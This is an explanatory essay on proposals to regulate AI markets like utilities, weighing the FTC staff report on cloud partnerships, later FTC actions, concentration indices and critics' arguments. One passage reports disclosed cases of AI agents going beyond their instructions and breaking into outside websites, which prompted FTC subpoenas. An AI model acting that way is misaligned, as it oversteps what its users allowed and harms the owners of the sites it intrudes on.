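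The staff also found that cloud companies learned a lot about developers they compete with. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on output from its partner's models. All three sell other companies' models alongside their own on their clouds and can see which ones customers use. Narechania and Sitaraman had made a similar point about cloud providers copying successful products. The FTC's other concern, that the partnerships might concentrate scarce engineers in a few firms, has less to do with their proposal, since rules on prices and access would hardly affect hiring.

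The two documents differ most in purpose. The staff report makes no recommendations, does not find that anyone broke the law, and states that it isn't an economic analysis. It says that "traditional antitrust tools and principles" would be enough for a fuller investigation. Narechania and Sitaraman want standing rules because they think antitrust cases come too late. Still, the staff's evidence is more useful to their argument than it would be in court. To win an antitrust case, the FTC would usually have to show that a partnership had harmed competition or probably would. Someone proposing a rule in advance can rely on a cloud company's motive and means to favour its partner, and the report documents both fairly well.

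### How the companies and two commissioners answered

The companies mostly defended the partnerships by citing their benefits. OpenAI said that designing hardware with Microsoft would make its models more capable and cheaper for customers, and Anthropic described its "deep collaboration" with Amazon on chips. In internal documents that FTC staff summarise, one company argued that few developers could go far beyond the best existing models, and that they needed a cloud partner to get enough computing power.

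At least one company also publicly denied that its investment depended on the promise to buy cloud services, saying that separate teams had negotiated the two. The staff were sceptical because several companies' documents suggested a link. One cloud company listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership.

Two Republican commissioners accepted the facts but objected to the staff's section on possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called it speculation based on a quick study of three deals, and advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". His criticism of the method was fair, because the staff had not collected evidence from competing developers or smaller cloud companies. But that section of the report most resembles the white paper, so he rejected most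 of what the two have in common.

Ferguson shared one of the concerns raised in the paper. He wrote that AI might be the greatest challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology companies, and that the FTC should make sure they did not control AI developers in order to blunt that challenge. But he warned the agency not to "charge headlong to regulate AI", which he said could strangle the industry or drive it abroad.

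Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him. She thought the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were shaping how AI markets develop, and suggested that the FTC might later examine whether contracts between cloud companies and developers restrict speech. Open Markets has also cited free speech in arguing for cloud regulation, so the issue appeals to people who otherwise disagree about regulation.

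### What the agencies have done since

Ferguson became chair soon after the report came out. Since then, the FTC does not seem to have brought a case over any of the three partnerships or proposed rules for them. British regulators investigated both Anthropic partnerships in 2024 and closed their inquiries before the FTC published its report.

Ferguson inherited a broader FTC antitrust investigation of Microsoft, and Fortune (2025) reported in March that he called the technology sector his highest priority. Microsoft said it was "working cooperatively with the agency". Ferguson had also backed a January filing supporting Elon Musk, who was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a more conventional business.

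The investigation was growing a year later, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). The FTC had demanded information from at least half a dozen competitors about Microsoft's licensing and other practices. It was investigating whether Microsoft illegally monopolises parts of business computing through its cloud software and AI products, including its assistant Copilot. The investigation overlaps with the white paper's subject, but an order against Microsoft would leave Amazon and Google unchanged.

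Ferguson's public view of the market now agrees with theirs in one respect. Casper (2026) reported in *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* that in August 2026 Ferguson called competition among developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and said the greater risk lay in chips, energy and construction. Companies with monopolies over these inputs could squeeze the developers that depend on them, he said. Sitaraman had told the FTC's summit much the same about the lower layers of the stack. But Ferguson wants to stop monopolists from acting illegally and companies from buying control of a bottleneck, and he proposed no duty to serve everyone on equal terms. Casper's account doesn't mention cloud computing, the layer that matters most to the proposal.

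The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for another reason, the dangers their technology may pose to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Both companies, and others, had disclosed cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions and breaking into outside websites. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year and also covered METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

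In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of safety incidents involving their AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* that OpenAI said it would "engage constructively". Both companies were among the five in the FTC's earlier 6(b) study, which had asked about their funding.

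## What do economists and industry say against it?

Goldstein and Salib (2026) respond to Narechania and Sitaraman by name in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*. Simon Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston. They chose Narechania and Sitaraman as their main target for two reasons: the economic argument resembles that of other writers who expect the AI market to become concentrated, and they find the call for regulation now clearer than anyone else's. Their reply covers only general-purpose models. It leaves out chips, cloud computing and the ties between layers, where Narechania and Sitaraman would apply their most important rules.

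The other critics oppose all or part of the wider antimonopoly position. Two of their texts predate the white paper. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for light regulation of AI in March 2023, and Vipra and Korinek, who share some of the paper's worries, published their analysis that September. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, sent comments to the Justice Department after the department's 2024 workshop and argues mainly with enforcers such as Lina Khan.

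### Are AI markets concentrated?

Antitrust agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. A monopoly has a 100 percent share, so it scores 100² = 10,000. Since 2023, the US agencies have classified markets with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated and scrutinized mergers in them more closely.

Three firms can lead a market whose index is well below that threshold. Suppose they have 30, 20 and 15 percent of the market, and 35 small firms have 1 percent each. The index is 900 + 400 + 225 + 35 = 1,560, even though the top three hold 65 percent. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about six.

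In *Artificial Intelligence*, Piyush Akimitsu (2026), an economist at the State University of New York, used the index to compare the layers of the AI supply chain. He collected published market shares as of July 2026. Where a source grouped small suppliers together, he left out their squared shares, so his figures are lower bounds. He doesn't cite Narechania or Sitaraman, but he criticizes the public debate for concentrating on what he thinks is the wrong layer.

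| Market | Leading share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| Gallium, a metal used in chips | 99% (China) | 9,804 |

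The cloud's score falls below the agencies' threshold for "highly concentrated", the term Narechania and Sitaraman use for it. The model score also counts against their prediction that many fields will end up with one or a few large models. Their case is stronger on hardware. Akimitsu gives no full index for AI processors, but he reports that one firm supplies about 86 percent of them, and that share alone would put the index near 7,400.

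The two low scores are also the least certain. The model figure comes from OpenRouter, which lets developers send requests to many companies' models, and Akimitsu warns that it isn't a census. Developers who use such a service can switch models easily, so the figure probably makes the market look more fragmented than it is. ICLE, which thinks fears of concentration are overblown, estimated that ChatGPT received 60 percent of visits to online AI tools. Squared, that share alone adds 3,600 to an index based on visits. The estimate is older and measures something else, but it shows how much the score depends on which market is measured.

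The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) puts the three big cloud providers' combined share at 74 percent in 2023. If their individual shares were 35, 25 and 14 percent, the concentration index would be a little over 2,000, and the market would count as highly concentrated after all.

A low index doesn't refute the argument about Azure and OpenAI either. The index scores each layer separately, so it doesn't reflect a cloud company's stake in a model developer, or the fact that some customers wouldn't switch clouds for a 20 percent discount. A provider with a fifth of the market can still exploit customers who can't leave. But the low score does matter for a start-up choosing its first cloud. Unlike a farmer with access to only one railroad, the start-up can go to another provider if Azure turns it away.

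Akimitsu also argues that American antitrust can't reach the most concentrated layers because they are in foreign or state hands, so he expects governments to rely on export controls and industrial policy. Utility rules have a similar limit. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that chip designers and manufacturers could be required to serve customers equally while chips are scarce. Congress could impose that on Nvidia, but it would have a much harder time imposing it on TSMC in Taiwan or ASML in the Netherlands. Of the tools Narechania and Sitaraman propose, industrial policy seems to fit the most concentrated layers best.

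### Can newcomers and open models discipline the leaders?

In a natural monopoly, the cost C of producing two quantities together is less than the cost of producing them separately: C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Goldstein and Salib accept that AI models at first appear to fit this definition, but argue that "fast-following" keeps the market competitive.

Goldstein and Salib's argument rests on the power law between capability and computing power, which means that each further gain takes a multiple of the computing power that went before. If one step up in capability takes ten times as much, a developer content to be one step behind pays a tenth of what the leader pays. Algorithms also become more efficient, so the cost of a given capability keeps falling. Goldstein and Salib conclude that matching the world's best model six months late is cheap, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek's v3, which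 followed OpenAI's GPT-4o. They expect this to remain true indefinitely.

Cheap imitation undermines the usual consequence of natural monopoly, that nobody else can afford to enter, and that consequence is what matters for policy. It doesn't strictly refute the definition, because a second training run is still an extra cost, however small, that a single firm could avoid.

The price data mostly support Goldstein and Salib. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, its quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent. The number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and developers usually stayed in that group for only months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic". It also notes that AI agents use so many more tokens (the units of text that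 developers charge for) that a customer's total bill may rise while prices fall.

In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sitaraman responded to DeepSeek's success and to Vice President J.D. Vance's claim, in a Paris speech, that "excessive regulation" keeps new companies out. He acknowledged that DeepSeek had matched or beaten the American leaders "with a fraction of the resources". He also called the model layer "more competitive" than chips and cloud, though he described even its newer firms as "well-resourced juggernauts". He answered Vance that long-term innovation comes from competition, which unregulated national champions would stifle. This is a reasonable defence of rules for the lower layers, but it gives less support to the original paper's forecast about models, which DeepSeek's arrival made harder to believe.

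Open models have also done better than Narechania and Sitaraman expected in their 2024 article. They wrote that these models "may quickly fall behind" proprietary models tied to big companies' other products. They pointed to Linux, which never seriously challenged Windows on the desktop, and to the browser Firefox, whose features larger rivals absorbed. But in July 2026, Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, according to Akimitsu.

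By the same count, American developers' models accounted for 33 percent. If Congress barred American companies from using Chinese models, it would remove much of the competition that critics cite against the proposal.

The other half of the open-source argument, that open models leave chips and clouds as concentrated as before, has held up better. Open models give customers more choice about where to run them, which weakens a cloud company's power to steer users to its partner, but they don't add a fourth big cloud company. The OECD similarly credits open models with lowering entry costs and putting pressure on prices, but warns that they can draw developers into a leading company's ecosystem.

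Critics also dispute how useful user data is, and so how strong Narechania and Sitaraman's feedback loop can be. ICLE replies that data has diminishing returns, so having enough matters more than having the most. Its main example is OpenAI, which overtook Google and Meta in chatbots even though both had far more user data. In April 2023, ChatGPT reportedly had 206.7 million unique visitors, compared with 19.5 million for Google's Bard.

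Goldstein and Salib add that most progress since late 2024 has come from reinforcement learning in virtual environments, where a model attempts hard problems, software checks the answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Progress then depends on the quality of the environments, which a developer can build without many users. The 2024 article, however, lists reinforcement learning among the methods that create a feedback loop, because it refers to systems that learn from their customers.

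Goldstein and Salib seem to have the stronger argument, but it is less favourable to small developers than it might seem. Vipra and Korinek had already pointed out that simulated environments and synthetic data reduce the need for human data but require more computing power. The advantage may then shift from companies with users to companies with data centres. OpenAI fits this account as well as it fits ICLE's, since it trained its models on Microsoft's cloud with Microsoft's money.

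Vipra and Korinek limited their forecast of natural monopoly to the most capable models. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, because developers there need less computing power and can find engineers more easily. They considered rules for the frontier much like Narechania and Sitaraman's, including reasonable prices and equal access. Two years later, in *Concentrating intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2025) described "fierce competition" among the leading developers as well, but still saw economies of scale that could concentrate the market later.

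Whether a six-month delay matters therefore depends on the customer. A company that summarises documents can use a six-month-old model, but a cybersecurity firm may not be able to. The OECD warns that developers could give selected large companies access to their most capable models and shut out others. The excluded firms would then have to wait for fast followers to catch up. Vipra and Korinek also thought that self-improving models could give a lasting lead to whoever invested most. If that happens, the gap between leaders and followers could widen, and the case for regulating models would be stronger.

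### Would utility rules slow innovation?

Thierer favors what he calls "permissionless innovation", under which companies may introduce new technology without asking first and the law deals with harms afterwards. Narechania and Sitaraman cite him as a leading example of the view they reject, which they describe as letting companies "run amok" until they do substantial damage. Their main reply is that restraining dominant platforms would bring investment back to start-ups.

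The two sides are partly discussing different rules. Thierer's objection is strongest against licensing, which would require a company to get approval before acting. A nondiscrimination rule lets anyone launch a model and limits how a cloud company treats its customers. The 2024 article still suggests licensing the users of clouds and models, but concedes in a footnote that the compliance work could raise barriers to entry.

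Narechania and Sitaraman also concede that rules in advance make sense only where the benefits exceed the costs, including the cost of badly aimed rules. The test is sensible, but they don't apply it to any of their own tools. They support separating the cloud from models with examples from other industries, but don't estimate whether the benefits would exceed the costs.

Goldstein and Salib think price and quality regulation would be especially harmful. A monopolist's high price drives away customers who would have paid more than the product cost to make. But the prospect of high prices also gives companies a reason to invest, which is why governments grant patents. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize, for the idea that some monopoly power can encourage innovation. A developer pays to train a model before earning anything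 from it, so it may not train the model if it expects a regulator to cap its prices later. Even if AI companies did have market power, Goldstein and Salib would do nothing about it for now.

This warning is hard to reconcile with the first half of Goldstein and Salib's argument. If followers turn each advance into a cheap commodity within six months, leading developers have been innovating rapidly without much lasting market power, so it is less clear that they need more of it. The warning also applies to some parts of the proposal more than others. Narechania and Sitaraman list rate regulation among their tools, but for the cloud they specifically suggest uniform, public prices at a level the company chooses. That would leave a developer such as OpenAI free to charge what it liked for its models. Extending the rule to models, which they also suggest, would more directly threaten the profits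 that Goldstein and Salib want to protect.

Goldstein and Salib worry about innovation by the companies that train frontier models, while Narechania and Sitaraman worry about innovation by the companies that build on those models. The Supreme Court has recognised the first concern. In *Trinko*, as Narechania and Sitaraman note, it said that making firms share the source of their advantage may reduce the incentive to invest, both for the monopolist and for rivals who could otherwise build their own.

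ICLE argues that some of the strongest rivals to a leader like OpenAI are large technology companies, so restricting them could protect the leader. ICLE was writing about antitrust enforcement, but the argument applies at least as strongly to structural separation. Google develops its own models and runs its own cloud, and a strict separation of the two layers would force it to give up one of them. Narechania and Sitaraman don't explain how that would affect competition among models. ICLE also cites research finding that compulsory data sharing can sometimes reduce competition in generative AI, which is relevant to Narechania and Sitaraman's suggestion that competitors train a model jointly.

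Regulated companies may also capture the regulator. Vipra and Korinek warn that leading developers could lobby for rules that keep rivals out, and the OECD has a similar concern about dominant firms that operate in several layers. Narechania and Sitaraman want to regulate early, before the companies gain more political power. That may help pass a law, but an agency that audits prices and chip allocation has to resist lobbying every year afterwards. Separation is less exposed to lobbying because it leaves the agency little to judge.

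### What would separation cost?

Companies can have good reasons to work in two layers. The economist Joseph Spengler showed in 1950 that a chain of monopolies charges more and sells less than a single company that owns the whole chain. Akimitsu cites this result as a reason to measure every layer, but it is also an argument against breaking companies up.

In a hypothetical market, customers buy 100 − p units of an AI service at a price of p dollars, and the service costs nothing to run. A company that owned both the only cloud and the only model would charge $50, sell 50 units and earn $2,500. If separate companies owned them, the cloud company would charge the developer $50 a unit, and the developer would add its own margin and charge customers $75. The higher price would cut sales to 25 units, and the two companies together would earn only $1,875.

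If many developers compete, however, they add almost no margin, so customers pay about $50 again even with separation. Critics who say that the model layer is fiercely competitive therefore can't make much use of Spengler's argument. But competition among developers also weakens the case for separation. The cloud company then earns the full $2,500 from its cloud alone, so it has no obvious reason to drive out developers it doesn't own.

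According to the one-monopoly-profit theory in economics, a monopolist generally gains nothing by extending its monopoly into a related market, because it can already collect the full profit from its own. Narechania and Sitaraman reply in a footnote that the theory has exceptions and that a platform may hold up other companies' applications to extract more money, which deters future innovation. The theory also assumes a cloud monopolist, but there are three large providers. Even so, their argument depends on Azure having a motive to favour OpenAI, so it needs a fuller response to the theory than a footnote.

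Narechania and Sitaraman accept that integration between chips and clouds may be worthwhile. General-purpose GPUs suit training, but a cloud company can design a specialised chip that answers users' queries more cheaply. They compare the issue to an old dispute over cable internet, in which some advocates wanted cable companies to open their lines to competing providers and others replied that good service required control of the equipment. They call the answer for AI "uncertain", since companies can use technical arguments to disguise commercial ones. Narechania and Sitaraman would rely on nondiscrimination and interoperability rules to limit the harm until regulators know more.

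As an example in favor of integration, Goldstein and Salib point to Google's own chips, which brought a new competitor into a market that Nvidia had nearly to itself. If owning a cloud helped Google challenge Nvidia, it might also help a company challenge OpenAI. Narechania and Sitaraman don't really explain why they are more patient in the first case than in the second.

ICLE defends partnerships between cloud companies and developers on similar grounds. Large technology companies have money, tolerate risk and already own the data centres that a developer needs. A shared stake can also protect both sides when they invest in each other. A developer that rewrites its software for Amazon's chips is vulnerable if Amazon later raises its prices, but Amazon has less reason to do that to a company it partly owns.

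ICLE was less convincing when it said that the deals it examined, including Amazon's with Anthropic, contained no competitively significant commitments from the developers. It relied on public reports, whereas FTC staff could demand documents. The staff later reported that Anthropic had made a spending commitment to Amazon, and that at least one of the partnerships they studied limited when the developer could release its own models. Such terms don't prove that a partnership harms competition, but they are hard to reconcile with ICLE's advice that these deals deserve no closer scrutiny than others.
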